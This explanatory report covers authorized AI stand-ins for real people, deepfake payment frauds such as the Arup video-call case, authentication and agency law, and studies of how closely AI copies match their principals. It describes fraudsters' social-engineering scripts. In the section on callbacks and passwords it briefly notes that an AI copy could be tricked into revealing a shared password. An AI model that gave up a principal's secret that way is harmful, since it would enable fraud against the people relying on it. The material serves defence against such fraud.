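# Authorized AI stand-ins for real people, and how to tell them from impersonations

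## What an AI stand-in is, and what it means to authenticate someone

An AI stand-in is an AI system that presents itself as a particular real person, or speaks for that person, by text, voice or video. Executives, doctors and politicians now use them, mostly to reach more people than they have time to meet. Suppose an employee in a company's finance department gets a video call from someone with the chief executive's face and voice, who asks them to pay an overdue invoice before the end of the day. The employee would see and hear the same thing whether the caller was the chief executive, an AI copy that the chief executive had set up to talk to staff, or a thief using a deepfake. A deepfake is realistic media made or altered by AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

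Both AI stand-ins for real people and fraudulent imitations of them exist. Meta has worked on an AI character of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2024, fraudsters used a video call with deepfaked colleagues to steal money from a company's Hong Kong office.

A stand-in's principal is the real person it represents. The recipient is the person or organization that deals with the stand-in and must decide whether to rely on it. A person's likeness is the face, voice and manner by which people recognize them. Impersonation is using that likeness without the person's authority to pass as them or as someone who speaks for them. A stand-in and an impersonation can therefore look and sound identical. They differ in whether the principal gave permission, which the recipient cannot see.

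### Forms and powers

The simplest form is a scripted video, in which software renders the principal speaking words that someone has written. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how the chief marketing officer of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, used one to "present" at a board meeting he could not attend. Other stand-ins are text chatbots. Greg Buzek, who runs a retail advisory firm, charges US$30 a month for conversations with one called Just Ask Greg AI. A third kind talks live. The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky has a voice double, Lennybot, that holds about 100 conversations a day. Students at Harvard Business School practise their pitches on video avatars of their professors, which ask follow-up questions.

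What a stand-in is allowed to do matters more to the recipient than its form. Some stand-ins only repeat words that the principal approved. Others answer freely, so the recipient hears sentences the principal has never seen. The most powerful stand-ins can commit the principal by accepting a price, approving a payment or signing something. None of the examples above can do this, though the caller in the finance department asks the employee to act as if it could.

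Some designers don't allow a stand-in to commit the person to anything. *From Role to Person* (2026) proposes "twin agents" that convey an absent colleague's expertise and ways of reasoning but never impersonate the colleague or act in their name. In practice, though, an answer can come close to a commitment. Stoller (2026), in *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin*, raises the prospect of AI twins at first interviews. An employer who asks such a twin about salary or a starting date will probably treat the reply as the candidate's own.

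### How one is built

Making a stand-in is now easy. The maker collects material by and about the principal, such as interviews, articles, emails and recordings, and gives some of it to a language model, an AI system trained on a very large amount of text to produce text. The maker also gives the model instructions, such as whom it represents, what tone to take and which subjects to refuse. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, built test copies of six people by giving GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, a written prompt and samples of each person's conversations. The Straits Times reports that Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, gave Anthropic's Claude podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. The manager copies that *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) examines are meant to reproduce a manager's decision logic as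 well as style.

Voice and face come from separate software. In a typical live system, one program turns the caller's speech into text, the language model writes a reply, and another program speaks it in the principal's voice. A video stand-in also adds a moving face. Companies such as Delphi, HeyGen and Synthesia sell parts of this ready-made. Because the likeness is added last, it is no evidence of who or what wrote the words. They could be a script the principal wrote, a language model's guess at what the principal would think, or text typed by someone who stole the likeness.

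### Four questions that a face used to answer

When only a living person could produce a familiar face that answered back, recognizing it settled four questions together. Is this a human? Which human? Are they present now? Did they authorize this? The last one was never quite automatic, since a chief executive can exceed her own powers, but an employee who heard the request from her own mouth at least knew that she had made it. On the finance department's call the four answers come apart:

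| What is on the call | Is it a human? | Which human? | Is the chief executive present now? | Did the chief executive authorize the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | Yes | The chief executive | Yes | Yes |
| An authorized copy | No | None, though it represents the chief executive | No | Only if the request is within the copy's scope |
| A fraudster wearing a live deepfake | Yes | The fraudster | No | No |
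| An old recording of the chief executive | A recording of one | The chief executive | No | Not this request |

Scope here means what a stand-in may say or do, including any limits on time, money or audience. A test that checks only whether someone is human would pass a human fraudster and reject an authorized stand-in, so it cannot replace a test for authorization.

Authentication, in the narrow sense, is checking that someone is who they claim to be. Engineers who build authentication systems no longer trust likeness alone. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set rules for logging in to online services. They allow a face or fingerprint only in combination with a physical device that the person holds, and they bar voice comparison entirely. One reason is that biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets", since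 anyone can photograph a face. Another is that the error rate NIST requires, no more than one false match in 10,000 attempts, assumes an impostor who makes no effort to look like the target.

The same guidelines treat presence and intent separately. A login method resists replay if an attacker cannot succeed by recording an exchange and playing it back. A phone's camera may capture its owner's face during unrelated use, so NIST asks for an explicit act, such as pressing a button, to show that the owner meant to approve something.

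An employee on a call might test the speaker with a question that only the chief executive should be able to answer. This helps against a crude fake, but less against a thief who has stolen company emails, and it can't distinguish the executive from an authorized copy with access to internal communications.

Meeting the real person also has value, however good a stand-in's answers are. Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at Harvard Business School with more than 500 students a year, offered them meetings with his AI double, but he told The Straits Times, "They actually want to meet me."

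### Agents and authority

The law has long dealt with whether one person authorized another's act, and who pays if they didn't. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American judge-made law, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that another, the agent, is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. An agent has actual authority for an act if they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has told or shown them, that the principal wants it done.

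If a car owner asks her brother to get the brakes repaired, he can plausibly order the parts on her behalf, but he can't open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. The brake-repair example comes from Open Casebook, an online collection of law-school teaching texts.

Now suppose the owner tells the garage that her brother handles everything to do with the car, but privately tells him to spend no more than $300. He agrees to a $900 repair. He had no actual authority to do so, but she owes the $900 because he had apparent authority, meaning that the garage reasonably believed he was authorized and got that belief from her. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the third party's, and that either belief must trace back to something the principal did. If the garage had only the brother's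 word that he spoke for his sister, apparent authority would not have bound her.

The rule can bind a principal even when the agent is dishonest. In a 1971 English case, the secretary of a furnishing company hired Rolls-Royces and Jaguars on company notepaper, supposedly for business, and drove them himself. He went to prison, but the Court of Appeal still held the company to the hire contracts because making such contracts was an ordinary part of a company secretary's job.

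A chief executive who tells her staff they can talk to her AI copy gives them a reason to rely on it, and a limit she wrote into its instructions but never announced may not protect her. A thief's deepfake carries no apparent authority because it does not result from anything she did. She could still be liable, though, because the American Law Institute also describes liability for someone who carelessly caused a false belief that a deal was made on their behalf, or who knew of the belief and did not take reasonable steps to correct it. An executive who learns that a fake is taking orders from her customers therefore has a legal reason to warn them quickly.

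Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission or credential before it expires. It ends an agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it, but apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. A copy whose permission to discuss prices has been switched off can therefore still have apparent authority to discuss them if customers reasonably believe it has permission.

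All of this applies to software by analogy. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law, and quotes the Restatement's commentary that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent. The people behind the program remain responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own misstatements. The tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible.

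When the chief executive approves a company payment, the legal principal is the company, and she is its agent. Her copy would be acting for the company through her, and under the Restatement an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so. She may therefore have no power to let a copy approve payments.

### Older stand-ins and how people checked them

A press secretary answers questions freely and can commit a politician to a position, but she does so as herself. Her appointment is public, she speaks from a known office, and the politician can contradict her later. Reporters know she isn't the politician, so they only have to judge how far she speaks for him.

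A signed letter carries the principal's own signature. The recipient can compare the handwriting with earlier letters or telephone the principal. The text is fixed, so the principal had the chance to read all of it before signing. Nobody takes a letter as proof that its writer is present.

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature in ink, so the person doesn't have to sign by hand. *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, considered whether a president could use one on legislation. It concluded that he could direct a subordinate to affix his signature, but stressed that he could not delegate the decision to approve the bill. The opinion drew on a long line of cases, including an 1892 Massachusetts ruling that a person may sign "by mark, by print, by stamp, or by the hand of another."

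That distinction between signing and deciding is sound, but it is hard to apply in practice because the signature does not record the decision.

Examiners can often spot an autopen signature by its even pressure on the paper, but that doesn't show who ordered it. In November 2025 Donald Trump declared void every document that Joe Biden had signed by autopen as president, alleging that others had used the machine without Biden's involvement. The Justice Department investigated but could not build a case. Evidence of who ordered a signature has to come from memos, witnesses and logs.

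A power of attorney, a document in which one person gives another the power to act for them, is the closest older equivalent of a stand-in that can commit its principal. The recipient can ask to see the document, which names the agent and lists the powers. Early courts cared a good deal about how the agent signed. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, *Combe's Case* of 1614 required an attorney to act in the principal's name, and in 1827 an Illinois court described the usual practice for deeds, in which the agent signed the principal's name and then his own, as agent. Anyone reading the deed could see whom it bound and who had signed it. The weak point was that the document looks the same after the principal has revoked the power.

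An AI stand-in can combine abilities that these older arrangements kept separate. A press secretary improvises but doesn't take on the politician's appearance, and an autopen only reproduces the president's signature. A live copy both imitates the person and improvises, and *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that recipients may then lose track of whether an act is by a person, for a person or merely about one.

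### Digital signatures and credentials

Most proposals for proving that a copy is authorized rely on digital signatures. Software generates a matching pair of keys, and the owner keeps one secret and publishes the other. To sign a message, the owner's software computes a code, called the signature, from the message and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes one digit of the amount on a signed invoice, the check fails. With a sound scheme, nobody without the secret key has a practical way to produce a signature that passes.

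If the signature check passes, something holding the secret key signed exactly this message. An old signed message passes as well as a new one, so the employee's computer usually sends a challenge, a new random number that the caller's device must sign. No earlier recording can contain the right reply. This test shows only that the key is present, and the key could be in a phone, a stolen laptop or the stand-in's own software.

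A signature scheme can also turn out to be mathematically weaker than expected. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack, found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The finding affected no system in production. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that the full attack ran within hours against a weaker version of the scheme, recovering keys and signing messages of the attacker's choice. Anyone who builds a system on signatures therefore needs a way to replace the signature scheme.

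A public key is only a number, so the recipient also needs to know whose it is. A credential can show this. It is a statement about a person or system that an issuer digitally signs and others can check. *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025), from the web standards consortium W3C, describes the roles involved. A university, as issuer, signs a statement that someone has a degree. The graduate, as holder, keeps it in a digital wallet and presents it. An employer, as verifier, checks the university's signature. W3C made version 2.0 of its data model for such credentials a formal standard in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*.

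In the finance department, the company could issue a credential stating that a certain key belongs to the chief executive's copy, and that the copy may explain company policy until the end of the year but may not approve payments. The employee's software would check the company's signature and the expiry date, confirm that the company had not revoked the credential, and then require the caller to prove that it holds the key. South and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that such checks would make third parties less dependent on appearances, and therefore on the doctrine of apparent authority.

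They would still have to decide whether to trust the issuer. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023) states that a credential can pass every check and still contain a false statement. The legal effect of a mistaken credential is also unclear. If the company's credential wrongly listed payments among the copy's powers, an employee or supplier might argue that the credential was the company's own representation and created apparent authority. Blycha and colleagues leave that question open.

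## The Hong Kong video-call fraud: why a face and a voice stopped being proof

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, had no such credential to check. He sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to fraudsters after a video call with people who looked and sounded like senior colleagues. The main official account is the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. It doesn't name the company, but Arup had told reporters a month earlier that it was the victim.

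### What the employee saw

The fraud began with an email. Someone posing as the chief financial officer at the UK head office invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, according to *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024).

The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that the employee recalled being invited to an encrypted meeting with four to six staff members. He said the "CFO" spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions, told him to send money to different accounts, and ended it in a hurry. Police said the fraudsters had also told other employees to attend, and had used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more credible to Hong Kong staff.

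Baron Chan, a senior police officer, said everyone on the group call except the victim was fake (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024). In earlier cases, he said, fraudsters had tricked victims in one-on-one video calls (South China Morning Post, *‘Everyone looked real’*). A group is probably more convincing because each familiar colleague seems to vouch for the others.

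After the call, the fraudsters sent further payment instructions by instant message. Within a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. He then checked with the UK head office and learned that he had not been talking to anyone he knew. Police received a report on 29 January.

Police concluded that the fraudsters had made the video conference in advance, using video and audio of the impersonated officer that they had downloaded from public websites. The Hong Kong government stated that there was "no interaction between the informant and the fraudster" during the meeting. The fraudsters played the recording, ended the meeting on a pretext, and continued the fraud by text.

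Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said nobody had broken into the company's systems. In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), he called the theft "technology-enhanced social engineering". Out of curiosity, he later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes, and he didn't find the result very convincing.

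### The check that would have stopped it

The employee checked with the UK head office a week too late. If he had called before the first transfer, using a number he already had rather than one from the fraudsters' email, the real chief financial officer could have told him there was no such deal. This would have worked however good the fakes were.

If the call was prerecorded, as police believe, asking a question would also have exposed the fraud, because nobody was there to answer. Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head and to test them in conversation. But the fraudsters had made it awkward to ask questions. Senior inspector Tyler Chan told The Standard that fraudsters like to pose as supervisors because subordinates tend not to interrupt them, and that they claim to be very busy so they can leave right after giving instructions.

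Fraudsters used the same approach again within months. In May 2024, an employee of a trading company in Hong Kong spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer, who told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million. Police again suspected that the video was altered public footage.

Asking a question is much less useful against a fraudster who can reply in the cloned voice. In February 2025 fraudsters in Italy used a clone of the defence minister Guido Crosetto's voice to ask wealthy businesspeople for money, supposedly to ransom journalists held in the Middle East. The targets included Giorgio Armani and Patrizio Bertelli of Prada, according to Gulf News' *Suspects identified in Italy minister fake voice scam*. The story was plausible because Iran had released the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala only weeks before. In the case that led Crosetto to raise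 the alarm, someone posing as a general followed the fake minister and asked for a large bank transfer.

Only Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, seems to have paid. He made two transfers totalling almost €1 million, and Milan prosecutors later froze the money in a Dutch account, according to LaPresse's *Milan, Crosetto scam, Moratti's money found in Dutch account* (2025). Geo News' *Scammer defrauds Italian businessman of €1m using AI voice* reports that he had expected reimbursement.

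Euronews (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the fraudsters had played a recording of Crosetto's voice or used software to change a speaker's voice in real time. A recording can't answer an unexpected question, but a person speaking through a voice filter can improvise and, if well prepared, might pass. A call to the minister's office would have exposed the fraud in either case.

### How well people and software spot fakes

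The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) reports that people correctly identify deepfakes only 55–60% of the time, compared with about 50% by guessing. Detection software does well in the laboratory, but its accuracy drops by 45–50% on real-world deepfakes, according to a copy of the same article in the AI Incident Database. Whether that means percentage points or a proportion, a detector that scored 95% in the laboratory would be right only about half the time. Both figures are second-hand summaries of research, so they are only a rough guide and don't give the odds for a particular call.

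Visible flaws are also an unreliable way to spot a fake, because they disappear as the software improves. Perry Carpenter of the security-training company KnowBe4 argues in Biometric Update's *Deepfakes, social engineering working together to ‘break human judgment’* that people should not expect every fake to have a visual or audio giveaway. He would rather they notice attempts to make them feel afraid or rushed, and then check through another channel.

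Banks face the same problem when they open accounts remotely. In Hong Kong in 2023, fraudsters with eight identity cards made 54 bank account registrations and 90 loan applications, and used deepfakes to fool facial recognition at least 20 times, according to RTTNews' *Hong Kong-based multinational company loses $25 mln in deepfake scam*. Face checks in use at the time could therefore fail repeatedly, but these figures don't measure how often banks' current checks would fail.

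More recent evidence comes largely from companies that sell identity checks. According to Biometric Update, Arif Mamedov, chief executive of the vendor Regula Forensics, told TechNewsWorld that deepfakes easily defeat systems that rely on static or replayable signals and lack liveness detection, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. Mike Engle of 1Kosmos, another vendor, warned that once a fraudster has enrolled under a fake identity, every later login check protects the fraudster. Vendors have an interest in saying this, but NIST, which doesn't sell identity checks, doesn't trust a face or voice alone either.

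### The two inferences

The Arup employee assumed that a caller who looked like someone he knew was that person. Deepfakes have made that inference unreliable. Detection software seems to support a different one, that a synthetic message is not from the person it depicts, but this holds only if that person never sends synthetic messages. When Wasabi's chief marketing officer sent an AI double to a board meeting, a good detector would have correctly flagged the video as synthetic, but a director who concluded that it was a fraud would have been wrong.

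The problem grows with the number of authorized messages. Suppose a chief executive's staff receive 10 synthetic messages in her likeness in a month, and all 10 are frauds. A perfect detector of synthetic messages flags all 10, so every flagged message is a fraud. She then sets up an authorized copy, which sends 990 messages a month. The detector now flags 1,000 messages, of which 10, or 1%, are frauds.

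These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general. With F fraudulent synthetic messages and A authorized ones, the share of alarms that are frauds is F / (F + A). A better detector doesn't change this. A detector that missed a tenth of each kind would flag 9 frauds and 891 authorized messages, so frauds would still be 1% of its alarms. Even a detector that works well measures only whether a message is synthetic, while the recipient wants to know whether it was authorized. Staff who investigate 99 harmless messages for every fraud will probably stop investigating.

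The alarm becomes useful again if the recipient also looks at what the message asks for. Suppose all 10 frauds ask for a payment. If the authorized copy never does, staff who know this can treat any synthetic payment request as a fraud. If 40 of the copy's 990 messages are legitimate payment requests, only 20% of synthetic payment requests are frauds.

| Synthetic messages considered | Frauds | Authorized | Chance that an alarm means fraud |
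|---|---|---|---|
| All, before the copy exists | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| All, once the copy is in use | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Payment requests, if the copy never makes them | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Payment requests, if the copy makes 40 | 10 | 40 | 20% |

So a narrow scope protects recipients as well as the principal, provided that the copy actually keeps to it.

A detector can also catch someone who falsely claims to be live on a call. The fake chief financial officer at Arup made that claim, so proof that the video was synthetic would have exposed him. But once staff know that their chief executive has an AI copy, a thief can present a deepfake as that copy instead of as the live executive, and any stiffness in the face or voice will seem normal.

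C2PA Content Credentials, a technical standard for recording a file's origin and edits, can help a person examine a video. But eWeek's *AI Face Cloning* (2026) points out that they don't authenticate whoever is making a request on a live call.

### Do callbacks and passwords already solve this?

For large payments inside a company, a finance director would be mostly right to say that none of this matters, because the company can ignore the face and check the request. eWeek recommends calling back on a number already in the company's directory before any transfer, and having a second employee confirm large or unusual ones. A callback would have saved Arup its money, and I don't expect any detector to do better for such payments.

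The main drawback of callbacks is that they take up the principal's time. If confirming each of the copy's 990 messages a month took the chief executive five minutes, she would spend more than 80 hours a month on it, and she set up the copy because she had no time to spare. Callbacks therefore suit rare, expensive requests. They also require a number that the recipient already trusts. A company's own staff usually have one, but a politician's voters or a doctor's online patients usually don't.

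People can mistake an incoming confirmation for a callback, even when the payment is large. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who seemed to be a senior lawyer then confirmed the request. Reuters's *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports, citing two unnamed sources, that fraudsters had sent the message and cloned the lawyer's voice. Molesini knew the lawyer personally, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), and the voice sounded right to him. The bank sent €95 million abroad, and about €36 million is still missing.

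Molesini's two sources seemed independent, but both had contacted him, and the same group controlled both. Involving a second employee didn't help either, because the finance director arranged the transfers on the real chairman's order, and checking who had given it would not have exposed the fraud.

Fraudsters also prepare for victims who think of checking. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people over an alleged $129 million fraud. According to Newsday's *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group used AI to mimic chief executives' voices and sometimes their faces, then sent employees to a fake lawyer. No court has yet tested the allegations. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes from a handwritten script for the lawyer's calls. If the employee asked whether any colleagues had signed the confidentiality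 agreement, the scripted reply was "answer is not yet". An employee who believed this would think that asking a colleague would breach confidentiality.

The group allegedly tried to take about $2.85 million from a New York investment bank and deceived an employee into authorizing a wire, but the back office stopped it. The indictment doesn't explain why the back office stepped in. Brinsa advises companies to have someone who was not on the call confirm the receiving account from information the callers didn't supply, and to back an employee who holds a payment even if the caller turns out to be the real boss.

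A shared password is quicker than a callback. The executive and the employee agree on a word in advance, and the caller has to say it. But each pair or team has to remember its own word and change it after use, since anyone who overhears or records it can repeat it. A thief who has read the company's messages may already have it. If the caller instead signs a new challenge with a cryptographic key each time, a recorded reply can't be reused, but the recipient still needs to know what the key's holder is authorized to do.

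Authorized copies also weaken both methods. If the chief executive lets her copy answer her phone, an employee who calls the stored number may reach the copy, and its "yes" doesn't show that she approved the payment. If she gives the copy the password, a correct answer no longer shows that she is on the line, and anyone who tricks the copy into revealing the password can use it too.

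## Experiments on how closely AI copies match the people they represent

Even when an employee knows she is talking to the chief executive's authorized copy, how far she should rely on it depends partly on whether the chief executive would have given the same answers. Some researchers have tested copies by asking friends of the person to tell the copy's messages from the real ones. Others have asked a person and a copy the same questions and compared their answers. Copies have often fooled friends in short chats, but they have been much worse at predicting how the person they represent would answer.

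### The Personal Imitation Game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and must tell which is which. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues adapted it in *Who are you?* (2026) to test whether a computer can pass as one particular person. In their Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players under false names: the target, who behaves normally, and an impersonator, who tries to pass as the target. All three know each other. They have to discuss a set topic, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so the judge can't just ask what the target gave her for her birthday.

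The researchers first had ten groups of three students play without any AI. The judges knew the players well but picked the right one in only 17 of 30 rounds, which is hardly better than guessing.

They then built a copy of the paper's lead author. He supplied 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, taken from six messaging and dating apps, as well as his results on a 120-question personality test, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, software searched the messages for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat and gave them, with the other material, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. They did not train the model on his messages. Each reply cost about four cents.

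Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years, played in pairs without knowing that an AI was involved. In the first round, the copy took the author's place as the target, one friend impersonated him, and the other friend judged. The judges chose the copy over the human impersonator in 7 of 10 games. In the last round, each friend chatted with both the author and the copy. They picked the author in 13 of 20 games and mistook the copy for him in the other 7.

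The samples are too small to establish that the copy imitates the author better than his friends do, or that it is worse at being him than he is. A fair coin tossed 20 times splits 13 to 7 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. In the last round, the author was also answering two chats at once, while a separate instance of the copy handled each chat.

When the researchers asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI. Exaggeration often gave the copy away. It used too many emojis, and one friend noticed three messages built the same way around "Yo bruh". Another pointed out that the copy said "let's gooooo" early in the conversation, whereas the author says it at the end. The copy also repeated points and summed up the discussion in tidy paragraphs.

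Other clues involved character and memory. One friend called the other players incompetent and got no reaction from the copy, though the real author would have argued back. The author mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had been to a bachelor party. The copy was given the same exchange but did not respond to the reference. The model's instructions to stay on topic may explain some of this.

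### Friends are harder to fool than strangers

Wellyanto and colleagues name two earlier studies of individual imitation. In the first, *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) made AI copies of 12 people and recruited 114 of their acquaintances as judges. Each judge had three-minute text chats with one partner at a time, then said whether that partner was the person they knew or an AI.

The best copy used Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on the person's own messages. With a searchable memory added, it passed as human in 44% of chats. Larger models that received only instructions, a sample chat and the memory did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in 25% of chats, OpenAI's o1 in 12.5% and GPT-4o in 5%. All these models date from 2024. The real people passed in only 71% of chats, so judges who knew they might be talking to an AI also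 rejected many real friends.

The other study, *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), used ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Judges saw the volunteer's real reply to a question mixed in with replies from several AI copies, and ranked them by how likely each was to be real. The copies were built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model. Seven acquaintances of the volunteer ranked the real reply first more often than any copy's. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked some of the copies' replies above the real ones.

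Neither study included a human impersonator, so neither could compare an AI copy with a friend imitating the same person. The Personal Imitation Game allows this comparison, but it would need many more rounds to produce a clear result.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that how closely a copy resembles someone always depends partly on who is judging and for how long. Most people who talk to a copy of a public figure, such as a politician, have never met that person, so they may find the copy convincing when a colleague would not.

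### Sounding like someone and deciding as they would

An AI copy can match its principal in two ways that are easy to confuse. It has resemblance if people take its words for the principal's, and agreement in judgment if it reaches the answers the principal would. A copy can have either without the other. For example, a well-briefed human assistant may write a memo that states exactly what the chief executive would decide but sounds nothing like her.

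A volunteer in Guo and colleagues' test, asked to choose between big cities and small ones, chose big cities. A copy fine-tuned on the volunteer's messages replied that it was a tough one and that both had their appeal. Another copy, which looked up old messages but had no fine-tuning, leaned towards big cities, in longer and more careful sentences. The acquaintances ranked the fine-tuned copy's evasive reply slightly higher. This is only one question, but it fits the wider result that fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, while looking up old messages helped more with opinions.

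Tests of resemblance mostly can't detect poor judgment. Nobody knows what Wellyanto and colleagues' lead author would have decided about the elephant, so his friends had nothing to check the copy's ideas against. In the rounds without AI, players relied mainly on word choice, spelling, emoji habits, and how outgoing or diligent someone seemed, and rarely on each other's values and preferences. A copy that gets the main clues right can pass without a test of its judgment.

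A copy's description of its own character is also weak evidence that it matches the person. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that models told to play different characters described themselves differently, but their behavior did not change to match. A copy of a chief executive could tell staff that it is as cautious with money as she is and still recommend things she would turn down.

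Suppose a chief executive would approve 90 of 100 requests and refuse 10. A copy that approves all 100 agrees with her 90% of the time, but it is wrong about every request she would have refused, and those are probably the ones where her judgment matters most. If the copy also writes exactly as she does, an employee who recognizes her phrasing has less reason to check the answer.

### How well twins predicted their own people

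In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers with those of their AI copies, or "digital twins". They ran 19 preregistered studies, publicly committing to their plans in advance. To create the twins, they gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of these people took part in the studies, and their twins then answered the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article.

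The researchers scored accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the largest possible distance:

accuracy = 1 − (average miss ÷ range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by 1 point out of a possible 6, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. This measure is generous, because someone who guesses 4 for everybody is never off by more than 3 points and so never scores below 0.5. A twin's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a model given less information about the person, or none.

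| What the answer was based on | Accuracy | Average miss if every scale ran from 1 to 7 | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 1.51 points | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 1.52 points | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 1.60 points | 0.080 |
| Random choice | 0.629 | 2.23 points | 0.001 |

Giving an AI twin more than 500 facts about a person reduced its average error by less than a tenth of a point, compared with giving it none. Twins given all these facts were not significantly more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts.

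The last column instead measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who also gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. If both twins answer 3, each is off by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but the two people are in the right order. Personal data helped more with ordering people this way, though a correlation of about 0.2 is still weak. It would be of some use to a market researcher who wants to know which customers are more likely to buy, but of little use to an employee who wants to know what a particular person would say.

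The twins also made consistent errors. Their answers varied less than the people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins relied on demographic stereotypes, and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their answers were also more favourable to technology than the people's answers, for example in accepting hiring by algorithm.

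Finally, the twins were too knowledgeable and too rational. When a question had a correct answer, they tended to give it even when the people they represented did not. This is a fault in a copy that is supposed to predict what its principal will do, though it may suit someone who wants good advice from a retail expert's chatbot. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as exact copies.

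*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of people's personality scores and similarly found that many models kept their average error low by predicting close to typical scores, which reveal little about the individual. GPT-4 was a partial exception.

### Will newer models or more data close the gap?

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and a company might have far more material on its chief executive than a set of survey answers. A newer model or more material could make a copy much better.

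A newer model did not help much when the data stayed the same. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the survey data. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, set to minimum randomness, still gave the best overall results, but the correlation rose only to 0.232. They then trained a conventional statistical model on real people's answers to the same questions it had to predict, and even with data from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the personal data contained little information about these particular answers, in which case a more capable model could not have predicted them much better.

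Richer data has clearly improved predictions of people's opinions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and collected survey answers. The current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4.1. They counted how often a copy chose exactly the same answer as its person on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, so their percentages are not comparable with Peng and colleagues' scores.

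Copies given only demographics matched 60.4% of answers, about the same as always choosing the most common answer. With the interview and survey material, they matched 72.8%. When asked again two weeks later, the people repeated only 79.5% of their own answers. If that is the realistic ceiling, the richer data closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographics-only copies and the ceiling. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 75.2% after fine-tuning on other participants' answers to the same questions.

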